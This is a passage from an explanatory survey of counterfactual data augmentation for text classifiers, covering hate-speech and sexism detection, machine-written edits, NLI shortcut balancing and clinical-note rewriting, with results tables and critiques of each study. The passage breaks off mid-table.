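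Sen and colleagues then looked at which words logistic regression weighted most heavily. The baseline sexism model had learned to use "football", while the augmented model gave more weight to gender words. They count this as less reliance on spurious features, because their word lists define gender words as "core" features of sexism. But a post can mention women without being sexist, so the new weights are not obviously better.

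### Harmless posts that mention a group

A year later, in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested for this problem. They kept only the out-of-domain posts that contained gender words (for sexism) or identity terms (for hate speech). They also used HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases, many of which mention a group harmlessly. For sexism they used the 509 cases about women. These are the percentages of harmless posts that each model wrongly flagged and of harmful posts that it caught:

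| Task, test and model | Harmless flagged, baseline | Harmless flagged, augmented | Harmful caught, baseline | Harmful caught, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts, BERT | 16 | 37 | 36 | 67 |
| Sexism, posts, logistic regression | 19 | 29 | 29 | 44 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, BERT | 32 | 49 | 43 | 59 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, logistic regression | 32 | 60 | 35 | 68 |
| Hate speech, posts, BERT | 36 | 43 | 56 | 76 |
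| Hate speech, posts, logistic regression | 12 | 31 | 7 | 47 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck, BERT | 24 | 8 | 65 | 87 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck, logistic regression | 45 | 50 | 53 | 72 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the augmented model flagged a larger share of both harmful and harmless posts. Often the increase was larger for harmful posts, so the model also became better at telling the two classes apart. BERT did not improve in this way on the HateCheck cases about women, where the share flagged rose by 16 points for harmful posts and 17 for harmless ones, although macro F1 still rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

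False alarms matter more in practice than in the sexism test, where about half of the posts are sexist. If only 1% of posts with gender words were sexist, then out of 10,000 such posts, the baseline BERT would catch 36 of the 100 sexist ones and wrongly flag about 1,580 others. The augmented BERT would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 3,660. Some of the wrongly flagged posts would come from people describing abuse they had received, the group that Sen and colleagues worry about most. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but the study didn't compare the models at equal false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how much of the augmented model's advantage would remain.

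### How the group word becomes the cue

The rise in false alarms follows from how the method works. In the film reviews, workers left "horror" alone, so it became equally common in both classes. In the sexism data, they usually changed only the gender word, so "should not" and "sport" appear in both classes, while "females" appears only in the sexist version.

Suppose a training set has 50 sexist and 50 harmless texts, and a gender word appears in 45 of the sexist ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Now replace 25 of the harmless texts with edited copies of sexist texts, in the proportions that Sen and colleagues used. If 5 of the 25 copies still contain a gender word, the counts change as follows:

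| Texts with a gender word | Sexist | Harmless | Share sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| With edits | 45 | 20 | 69% |

The gender word is now a stronger sign of sexism than before, and the words around it are weaker signs. A model trained on these texts may therefore learn to flag harmless posts about women.

If this is right, false alarms should rise even on text from the training source, and they did. In the sexism data from that source, the augmented BERT wrongly flagged 41% of harmless texts containing gender words, compared with 21% for the baseline. The kind of edit should matter too. On HateCheck, models trained on construct-driven edits alone had the highest false-alarm rates for both tasks. On the sexism texts from the training source, logistic regression wrongly flagged 35% of harmless texts when trained on construct-driven edits and 23% when trained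 on the other kind. But the rates for BERT were 29% and 27%, so the effect may be small for a model that uses context.

The exception in the larger table also fits. In the hate-speech data, 55% of the edits changed emotive words, so the same group was often named in both a hateful and a harmless text. Sen and colleagues found that the augmented BERT no longer misclassified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They recommend mixing the two kinds of edit, which for hate speech reduced false alarms on HateCheck without lowering F1.

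### Human and machine edits

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked whether software could write the edits. They compared the existing human edits with edits from Polyjuice (based on GPT-2), Flan-T5 (an open Google model) and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5). They fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on each kind of data, with equal amounts of text, and tested it on HateCheck, three outside datasets for sexism and four for hate speech.

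Human edits led to the best average out-of-domain score for hate speech, and ChatGPT's edits led to the second best. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly on both tasks.

Two of the researchers read 100 machine edits from each system for each task and judged that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits had failed to flip the label. ChatGPT failed 14% of the time on sexism and 42% on hate speech, so the other two systems failed about four times in five on average. Flan-T5, for example, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", and the new sentence was added to the training set as non-sexist. Some of ChatGPT's refusals to write hate speech also passed the filters and were added as hate speech.

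The researchers attribute the weaker systems' failures to edits that were too small. Edit size can't fully explain the results on the sexism data, because people changed 2.4 tokens on average and Flan-T5 changed 2.6. People seem to have chosen better words to change. ChatGPT made much larger edits, averaging 11.6 tokens.

ChatGPT's hateful edits were also formulaic. It turned three harmless sentences about a Muslim, a Polish and a Chinese acquaintance into insults, each time using the word "filthy". Sen and colleagues found that RoBERTa learned ChatGPT's hate-speech edits more easily than human ones, and suspect these edits were too easy for the model to gain much from them. Adding an identity term also made a hateful edit easier to learn, so ChatGPT's edits could worsen the false-alarm problem.

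The comparison favoured the human edits in one respect, because earlier researchers had checked them and thrown out invalid ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked before training, because automation saves less if someone has to read every edit. By contrast, *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports that hate-speech models trained on edits by language models can outperform those trained with human-based methods.

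### Augmentation since 2025

Better machine edits have not removed the false alarms. In *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmless Reddit comments as hateful ones. A classifier steered the rewriting towards hate speech, and a similarity threshold rejected any version that had drifted too far from the original. They added 800 of these edits to 1,000 hateful and 4,000 normal comments and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large:

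| Test | Recall, before / after | Precision, before / after | Macro F1, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.829 / 0.830 |
| AbuseEval | 0.53 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.696 / 0.750 |
| LatentHate | 0.76 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.681 / 0.578 |

LatentHate has equal numbers of hateful and normal posts, so these figures imply that the share of normal posts wrongly flagged as hateful rose from about 39% to 70%. Six other ways of generating the extra data, including two with GPT-4o-mini, also improved results on AbuseEval and worsened them on LatentHate.

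Supranes and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the datasets' definitions. AbuseEval and the edits both contain many general insults, whereas LatentHate's definition requires an attack on a social group. When a classifier trained on LatentHate guided the rewriting instead, the score on LatentHate recovered to 0.654, still below that of the model trained without edits. The experiment has no baseline trained on the same amount of data. The additions also raised the share of hateful training examples from 20% to 31%, which alone could make a model flag more posts.

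Other systems rewrite harmful text to make it harmless. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to find the span that breaks a content policy and rewrite only that span. *Labels or Input?* (2025) does something similar for hateful memes and reports higher F1. If the rewritten part usually contains the group word, these edits could create the same imbalance as the sexism data.

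Swapping the group and keeping the label avoids that imbalance. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) took 2,649 Dutch posts that named a social group and used four methods to generate between 15,000 and 49,000 copies naming other groups instead. A Dutch version of BERT then correctly classified 81–84% of appropriate posts, up from 72%, but only 80–81% of offensive posts, down from 91%. The label-flipping edits had the opposite effect. The method assumes that a sentence is equally hateful whoever it is about, which people may dispute. Bauer and colleagues treat "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as equally hateful, for example, even in the Netherlands.

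In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) generated about 364,000 posts in which every group and every hostile phrase appears equally often in each class. Replacing three quarters of the real training posts with the generated posts raised F1 on new combinations of groups and phrases from 46–47% to 49–50%, but ordinary classifiers then did 12% worse on real posts. Models that first labelled the parts of a post, such as its target or a threat, lost less than 2%, but they raised more false alarms in two tests made up entirely of harmless posts.

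Current language models can classify posts without fine-tuning, and their errors look different. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four of them HateCheck sentences that differed only in the group named. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 95%, although HateCheck has been public since 2021 and may have been in their training data. Differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared on these matched sentences. On the full test suite, they had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

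Two of the models missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, by 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. When Hy4 missed such a sentence, its stated reason was usually that the remark was personal dislike or concerned one individual, though it classified the same wording as an attack on a group when the target was, for example, trans people. The gap remained after Wang and Song added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

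## Counterfactuals written by language models

If CAD fails because people keep making the same few edits, one remedy is to have language models write a larger and more varied set. This is cheap, but in the hate-speech experiments many machine edits failed to flip the label, and ChatGPT's successful ones were formulaic. Most systems therefore choose which words to change, generate a replacement, check whether the label has changed, and discard the failures.

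### Choosing, writing and checking

In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) automated all four steps. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on the original examples and used its gradients to find the words that most affected its output. The system blanked out those words, and T5 filled the gaps, given the label the new text should have. The classifier then labeled the result, and the system kept it only if the two labels agreed. In one pair, the premise describes men riding bicycles in a line and the hypothesis describes them riding together. To get a contradiction, T5 placed the men in a crowded café.

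T5 tends to put the original words back, whatever label it receives, because it learned the task by reconstructing blanked-out text. Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for giving the original words a high probability under a different label. The penalty raised the share of label-flipping edits from 42% to 69%.

The final check is partly circular, because the classifier was trained on the original data and has probably learned the shortcuts in it. It may approve a supposed contradiction because T5 inserted "nobody", and reject a correct entailment because it contains the same word, so the filter can remove the most useful edits.

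The system still improved accuracy on MultiNLI. The researchers started with 20,000 SNLI pairs and generated one edit of each before filtering. These are the results on one half of MultiNLI's validation data, in percent correct:

| Model | SNLI pairs only | With human edits | With AutoCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.0 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 69.3 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
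| RoBERTa-large | 80.1 | 81.9 | 82.3 |

BERT gained 5 to 7 points but RoBERTa only 1 to 2, and RoBERTa-base lost 2 points on the NLI Stress Tests. There is no baseline trained on additional ordinary pairs, so some of BERT's improvement could come from having more text. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary SNLI also rose from 84.8% to 87.3%, as one would expect from extra data.

### Borrowing words from real text

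GPT-3 has some of the same habits as human editors. When asked to contradict "My taxes are $135", for example, it wrote "My taxes are not $135". *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) supplies GPT-3 with words from existing text to encourage more variety.

Their system searches millions of sentences for any that could serve as a rough counterfactual to the seed. The search uses two BERT models, trained on known counterfactual pairs to move a seed's representation towards its counterfactual and away from its paraphrases. GPT-3 then edits the seed using words from the retrieved sentences. For the tax example, the search found a sentence about someone's sister spending over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use, and GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". Negations made up about 7% of the NLI edits, compared with 15% when GPT-3 worked without the search.

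For film reviews, Dixit and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, on the full IMDb training set plus 1,700 additional examples of different kinds:

| Training data | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb only | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| With Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| With human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 |
| With GPT-3 edits, no search | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
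| With CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

Adding CORE's edits to the training data raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points over training on IMDb alone. They beat the human edits on all three tests, though the human edits were better on the IMDb contrast sets. The Amazon reviews are meant as the size-matched baseline, but adding them lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points. That drop is hard to explain, since they are only 1,700 ordinary film reviews added to a training set of about 25,000. The model trained on IMDb alone is probably the safer comparison.

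The NLI results are closer. Adding 9,500 CORE edits to MultiNLI raised accuracy on SNLI from 83.8% to 84.3% and on HANS from 68.2% to 72.6%. Adding a similar number of new pairs written by GPT-3 and labelled by people gave 84.9% and 70.9%. GPT-3's edits without the search lowered the HANS score to 64.4%, so careless generation may strengthen the word-overlap shortcut.

Dixit and colleagues read a sample of 100 edits and found that about 40% had the wrong label for each task. One possible reason such noisy data still helps is that even a failed edit balances the shortcut across labels. If GPT-3 fails to turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, the training set still contains "horror" under a positive label. The wrong label mainly distorts what a model learns about the sentiment words.

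The earlier two-feature model shows how this could work. Suppose there are as many edits as originals, and 40% of the edits have a flipped label but an unchanged robust feature. Least-squares regression then gives the robust feature a weight of 0.31 and the shortcut a weight of −0.06. With perfect edits the weights would be 0.5 and zero, and with no edits both would be one third. The noisy edits still remove most of the reliance on the shortcut, although CORE's edits were a much smaller part of the training data than this example assumes.

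### Looser edits

Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement that edits be small. They used one copy of GPT-2 trained only on positive sentences and another trained only on negative ones. To reverse the sentiment of a negative sentence, they had the positive copy write a new sentence that had to mention the same things, such as "movie" and "plot devices". They found these terms with ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.

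In one seed review, a player regrets having to rent a Dreamcast to play a game but can't wait to buy the game for another console. An earlier system that swaps words for their antonyms changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive. GPT-2 kept the opening and wrote that the player couldn't recommend the game.

In a size-matched comparison, with 2,203 edits in a training set of 8,173 sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon, from 77.9% to 78.7% on Twitter, and hardly at all on Yelp. Only about half of the generated edits that the researchers checked had changed the sentiment, so these gains also came from training on noisy labels.

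When GPT-2 didn't have to mention the seed's concepts, it produced a new sentence with the opposite sentiment rather than an edit of the seed. Training on those sentences gave lower accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Increasing the number of edits from 4,732 to 7,489 kept raising accuracy on the IMDb contrast sets, but accuracy on Amazon levelled off.

### Tens of thousands of premises

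Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, generated edits for NLI on a much larger scale. They split each premise into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and asked a later version of GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a different label would fit. The hypothesis stayed the same. They discarded edits that relied on common negation words or made the premise and hypothesis overlap too much. A DeBERTa model trained for NLI then checked how far the edit had raised the probability of the new label:

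shift = *P*(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − *P*(new label | original premise, hypothesis)

The system keeps edits that cause a large shift in a label's probability. If an edit raises the probability of "entailment" from 5% to 90%, the shift is 0.85. In a check of 510 edits, crowdworkers agreed with the intended label 83% of the time, about the same as for the human edits. GPT-3 was worse than people at writing contradictions, probably because adding unusual details tends to make a pair neutral.

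Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on several datasets. The test called MultiNLI-hard contains pairs that are difficult to label from the hypothesis alone, and QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not answer it:

| Training data | Pairs | MultiNLI-hard (two halves) | QNLI | Stress tests | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of SNLI | 100,000 | 78.0 / 79.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
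| Sample and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0 / 79.0 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 65.5 |
| Sample and DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5 / 80.2 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| DISCO only | 75,000 | 79.2 / 79.5 | 79.1 | 76.3 | 70.7 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5 / 78.2 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 73.1 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.7 points on MultiNLI-hard and QNLI, from 76.7% to 79.4%. The baseline was trained on 65,000 fewer pairs, but that can't explain much of the gain, because training on all of SNLI hardly changed accuracy on MultiNLI-hard and lowered it on QNLI. Training on the 75,000 DISCO pairs alone did better on both. This is some of the best evidence that generated edits can help where adding ordinary data doesn't. On HANS, however, the model trained on all of SNLI scored highest.

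The paper also reports an average gain of 6.5 points on seven robustness tests, from 71.0% to 77.5%, but the individual scores in its results table average 74.8% and 79.9%, a gain of about 5 points.

Two other parts of the pipeline could have contributed. The researchers chose seeds that a model had found ambiguous during training, and such examples may improve robustness even unedited. The filter also passes on some of what a strong NLI model has learned. A fairer baseline would use the same ambiguous seeds, plus ordinary pairs that the same DeBERTa model had checked.

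### Rewriting a text through its facts

By 2025, researchers could use language models for more of the pipeline. In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that different classifiers rely on different words. They trained four classifiers on IMDb and listed each classifier's five most important words in each review. All four lists shared a word in fewer than 10% of cases, although at least two lists usually shared one.

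CoBA has five classifiers vote on which words are important. Words that a majority marks as important are "principal" words, which are assumed to determine the label. Words that only a minority marks are suspect. A developer can also add suspect words by hand.

GPT-4o-mini then breaks the text into triples of subject, predicate and object. "Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The system does not change any triple that contains a suspect word. Among the remaining triples, it rewrites those that contain principal words to fit the opposite label. It shuffles the rest, drops a few, and swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she". Finally, GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the triples.

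One negative review complains about a film's muddled timeline and says that the film is worth watching "but not great". A crowdworker's revision removed both criticisms. CoBA kept the complaint about the timeline but called the film great overall. Examples like CoBA's are useful because real positive reviews often contain complaints.

The vote is a questionable way to find shortcuts, though. It can identify the quirks of individual classifiers, but the best-known shortcuts come from the training data, so most classifiers learn them. All five would probably pick out "nobody" in an SNLI hypothesis. CoBA would then treat it as a principal word and change it, but breaking the shortcut requires keeping the word and changing the label. The vote can also flag the wrong words, since a real sentiment word counts as a suspected shortcut if only two classifiers rank it in their top five.

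Jin and colleagues tested models trained on IMDb on two other sets of reviews. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 50%:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| Rule-based word changes | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| AutoCAD | 80.1 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini paraphrases | 83.0 | 71.6 |
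| CoBA | 83.2 | 74.0 |
| ReAct | 84.5 | 75.3 |

On SST-2, CoBA is only 0.2 points ahead of paraphrases that keep the label, so most of that gain doesn't depend on counterfactuals. On Yelp, it leads them by 2.4 points. ReAct, which generates no data, beats CoBA on both datasets.

It is also unclear what these scores measure. ReAct is a method for detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source, and its scores here come from a benchmark of such methods. If the other rows use the same measure, the table shows how well each model distinguishes outside reviews from IMDb reviews, not how well it judges their sentiment. That would explain the low baseline. In Qiu and colleagues' runs, a BERT model trained on only 3,400 reviews correctly classified the sentiment of 82.6% of SST-2 and 91.0% of Yelp.

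The baseline is suspiciously low on Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews as well. Jin and colleagues report an accuracy of 52.3% for BERT without augmentation and 87.2% with CoBA, but Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 88.3% on revised reviews after training on 19,000 ordinary ones. The results on the revised SNLI pairs are more believable. CoBA raised accuracy on those pairs from 70.2% to 75.8%, and AutoCAD reached 75.6%.

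The ablations, which remove or vary parts of the method, use accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews:

| Version of CoBA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No shuffling or gender swaps | 94.9 |
| Shuffling only | 95.7 |
| Gender swaps only | 92.9 |
| Both | 95.4 |

Shuffling alone gave higher accuracy than the full method. The paper describes the first row as a version that rebuilds the text from unmodified triples. If that description is literal, rewording the reviews accounts for most of the improvement over the 91.5% that BERT reached without augmentation. The gender swaps lowered accuracy, but their purpose is to reduce stereotyping. After further pretraining on CoBA's text, BERT came much closer to neutral on two tests of stereotyped language.

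Accuracy varied irregularly with the number of voting classifiers. It was 93.5% with one, 93.1% with three, 95.4% with five and 94.1% with seven. If voting reliably found better words, three classifiers should have beaten one. None of these ablations used text from another source, so they don't show which part of CoBA helps when a shortcut fails. CoBA also never checks the labels of its finished texts, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't closely evaluate how accurately GPT-4o-mini takes texts apart and rebuilds them.

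### Finding phrases and rewriting the premise

Román Jaimes looks for shortcuts in the data instead of in the classifiers. The method gives each two-word phrase *w* and label *l* a score:

score(*w*, *l*) = log count(*w*, *l*) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*))

The first factor, the logarithm of the count, slightly favours frequent phrases. The second measures how much more common the label is when the phrase is present. An older version of the score uses the count itself, which ranks "in the" highest for contradiction, even though only 42% of its 33,127 occurrences in SNLI's training data are in contradictions. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. With the logarithm, it scores 8.3 and "in the" scores only about 2.2.

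GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of 14,631 training pairs containing the highest-scoring phrases, so that each pair's label changed. In one example, it changed a premise about two boys jumping on a trampoline to say that they were inside, which contradicts the hypothesis that they are outside. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to approve each rewrite. ELECTRA-Small had already trained on all of SNLI, and it then trained on the original pairs and their rewrites, along with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

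The model's consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by one point. Combined with the accuracy on individual pairs, these figures imply that the model originally got exactly one of the two versions right in 36% of cases, and in 19% after training. It almost never got both wrong. The amount of data can't explain the improvement, since the baseline had already seen over half a million pairs.

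But this was an aligned test, with 468 originals and a rewrite of each, so the model could have learned regularities in how the pipeline rewrites premises. For example, the pipeline is designed to turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so it never creates a neutral pair. As a result, "nobody is" appears equally often with contradiction and entailment in the new data, but never with neutral. The phrase no longer identifies the correct label, but it still rules out one of the three, in both training and test.

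The approval step may introduce another regularity. The two judges were prompted to assume that anything a premise leaves out isn't in the scene. Román Jaimes argues that this is how SNLI's photo captions work, but applying it strictly turns some neutral pairs into contradictions. A model that learns the rule from these pairs could do worse on MultiNLI, where a premise may come from a phone call.

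The choice of ELECTRA-Small also matters, since a small model probably has more to gain. AutoCAD's benefit was much smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT, and the human NLI edits showed the same tendency. Independent tests already exist, such as Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises, which also keep the hypothesis fixed but were written by people and cover all three labels. Another is HANS, which would show whether the training affects a shortcut that no list of two-word phrases can capture. Without a result on a test like these, the gain in consistency shows that ELECTRA-Small learned to handle this kind of rewrite, but it is little evidence about other cases where the shortcut fails.

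### How much balancing can do

Any method that balances a list of phrases may leave unlisted ones unchanged, and a large dataset can contain many of them. Gardner and colleagues show that if people collect examples with any bias, statistically significant links between words and labels become more likely as the dataset grows. Suppose 52% of the reviews containing some irrelevant word are positive. With 100 such reviews, the excess over 50% is 0.4 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from chance, but with 10,000 it is 4 standard errors. The link is equally strong in both cases, but the larger dataset gives a model enough examples to learn it.

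Counterfactual edits can also contain words that are strongly tied to one label. When Dixit and colleagues applied this statistical test to film reviews, they found several such words in the human edits and fewer in CORE's. This fits with the crowdworkers' tendency to use words like "great" and "best".

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) takes the argument further and describes an arms race between datasets and models. Balancing every single word isn't enough, because a model can also use combinations of words. Take two words that have nothing to do with a film's quality:

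| Reviews containing | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "sequel" but not "summer" | 40 | 10 |
| "summer" but not "sequel" | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 40 |

Each of the two words appears in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, so neither predicts the label alone, but together they predict a negative review 80% of the time. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, even before counting combinations of three. Balancing every combination would also balance useful ones such as "not good", leaving a model nothing to learn from.

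The paper also criticizes balancing for removing useful knowledge. In the SNLI phrase list, for example, "is sleeping" has one of the highest scores for contradiction, probably because annotators found it an easy way to contradict a caption. But sleeping is incompatible with most of what people do in photographs, so a reader who hadn't fully understood the premise would be right to guess "contradiction". Balancing the phrase trains a model not to make that guess.

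Wen and colleagues answer the first complaint by pointing out that label-flipping edits don't need a list of shortcuts. These edits also balance combinations: if a review contains both "sequel" and "summer", so does its edited copy, which has the opposite label. This answer works well for broad edits of ordinary examples, but applies less to a method that only edits examples containing a listed phrase. It doesn't answer the second complaint and may strengthen it, since edits balance the robust features they miss as well as the shortcuts.

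*Informativeness and Invariance* rejects the goal of removing every correlation. Almost every word will be correlated with the label to some degree, so someone who knows the domain has to decide which correlations are likely to cause failures. The paper also shows that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. For example, "not" might appear equally often in good and bad reviews, because people write both "not good" and "not bad". Someone counting words could miss its effect, even though deleting it would reverse the meaning of either phrase.

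The objection seems to rule out a dataset without shortcuts, but it has less force against the more modest aim of making a model fail less often when a particular shortcut stops working. Mixing in ordinary examples can preserve most of the useful signal, as ELECTRA-Small's one-point loss suggests. But balanced word counts don't show that a method has achieved even the modest aim, so the missing independent tests matter a great deal.

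### Edits in six languages

Nearly all of this work is in English. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested edits by three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B) in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Each model had to find the words that mattered most to the label and replace them with words that fit a new label. The texts came from XNLI, a multilingual extension of MultiNLI, and SIB200, which sorts sentences into seven topics such as politics and travel.

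The immediate goal was to change the prediction of a multilingual version of BERT. On XNLI, Llama's edits changed it 51% of the time in English but only 34% in Swahili. When Llama wrote the edits in English and then translated them, the Swahili rate rose to 45%, but the edited text was much less similar to the original.

Wang and colleagues found four common errors. Sometimes the models returned the text unchanged (6.7% of cases on SIB200 and 2.1% on XNLI). Sometimes they added a "not" that didn't produce the intended label. Other edits contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that an event had taken place and also that it was forbidden. When asked for Arabic or Swahili, the models sometimes answered in English.

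To test the edits as training data, the researchers fine-tuned multilingual BERT on examples in all six languages, with and without the edits. These are the accuracies on XNLI without edits and the changes from adding each model's edits:

| Language | No edits | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Arabic | 63.2 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| German | 67.6 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
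| Spanish | 68.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Hindi | 62.0 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | −1.3 | −3.4 | −3.8 |

The gains are modest and may come from the extra training data rather than the counterfactual edits as such, since the baseline was trained on less data. When the original examples were only in English, adding edits improved accuracy in English but lowered it in most of the other comparisons, by up to 5 points for Arabic. On SIB200, some scores rose and others fell. The scores change in steps of about one point, which implies a test set of only 99 sentences, so most of the differences amount to one to three sentences. Accuracy in Swahili fell with all three models' edits, by 2 to 8 points.

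The researchers blame the poor quality of the edits. On SIB200 especially, many edits changed BERT's prediction without changing the correct topic, so they entered the training data with the wrong label. Removing the unchanged copies and the edits in the wrong language improved the results overall, though the size of the gain varied by language. For Swahili on XNLI, edits from the larger generator, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, harmed the results more than those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

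## Clinical notes: editing the misleading attribute instead of the label

Feder and colleagues' survey of causal inference describes a hypothetical classifier that learned a hospital's boilerplate instead of the signs of a disease. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in real notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, and each caregiver has their own writing style, so a model can use style to predict the diagnosis.

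Flipping the label would be awkward here, because an editor removing pneumonia from a note would have to change the symptoms, X-ray, drugs and follow-up plan consistently. Any clinical fact the editor missed would lose its value as evidence, as in Joshi and He's linear model. Feder and colleagues keep the diagnosis and rewrite the note as if someone else had written it. If the rewriting is accurate, every clinical fact still predicts the label and only the style stops predicting it.

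### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this goal formally. Let *Z* be an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the caregiver, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z*′ (ignoring cases of probability zero):

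*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

Nobody can check this directly, because only one caregiver wrote each note, but one consequence can be tested with ordinary data. When the label influences the text, as an illness influences what a doctor writes, an invariant model's predictions are independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. For example, pneumonia patients should get the same distribution of predictions whoever wrote their notes. Across all patients, predictions can still differ between doctors, since a doctor who treats more pneumonia should have more notes classified as pneumonia.

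Veitch and colleagues turn the condition into a training penalty, which needs no rewritten text. The penalty takes a different form when the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. In one experiment, they trained BERT to predict helpfulness from Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the misleading attribute. Label and sentiment matched in only 30% of the training data, because positive reviews were usually unhelpful and negative ones usually helpful. When they reversed the link, so that the two matched in 80% of test cases, BERT without the penalty did worse than guessing. The appropriate form of the penalty made accuracy much more stable, but left the model somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

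A model can satisfy the condition without being counterfactually invariant, because invariance must hold for every example and the condition applies only to groups of examples. Training on rewritten notes encourages invariance more directly, but it works only if the rewrites are accurate.

### Estimating another caregiver's note

A language model trained to copy a caregiver's style can learn patients' conditions as part of that style. If a doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may add a false reading to another patient's note. Feder and colleagues therefore use auxiliary data, such as medications, lab results and vital signs, to find similar patients with notes by different caregivers.

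They combine this matching with difference-in-differences, a method economists use when they can't run a randomised experiment. For example, to estimate how a higher minimum wage affected employment in one state, a researcher takes the change in employment there and subtracts the change in a similar state that kept its old minimum wage.

With clinical notes, the two points in time are a progress note, written during the stay, and the discharge summary. Suppose Dr Adams wrote both for patient 1. Dr Adams also wrote the progress note for patient 2, who has the same diagnosis and similar test results, but Dr Baker wrote that patient's discharge summary. The estimate of what Dr Baker would have written about patient 1 is:

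summary 1 by Baker = progress note 1 + (summary 2 by Baker − progress note 2)

The subtraction is possible because a language model has converted each note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Suppose the progress notes are (2, 5) and (3, 4) and Baker's summary is (4, 8). Subtracting the second progress note from the summary gives (1, 4), and adding that difference to the first progress note gives (3, 9), the estimate for patient 1. The classifier trains on this estimate with patient 1's original label. In the main clinical experiments, the language model produces vectors and doesn't write new notes.

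The calculation assumes that both patients' notes would have changed in the same way under Dr Baker. If patient 2 developed a complication between the two notes and patient 1 didn't, the complication is wrongly counted as part of the style.

A second version of the method does produce text. It gives a language model the original and some matched examples with the desired attribute, and asks it to rewrite the original in the style of the examples.

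### Rewriting compared with reweighting

There is a simpler way to break the link between caregiver and diagnosis, which is to give rare combinations more weight in training. Consider 1,000 notes by two doctors:

| Caregiver | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
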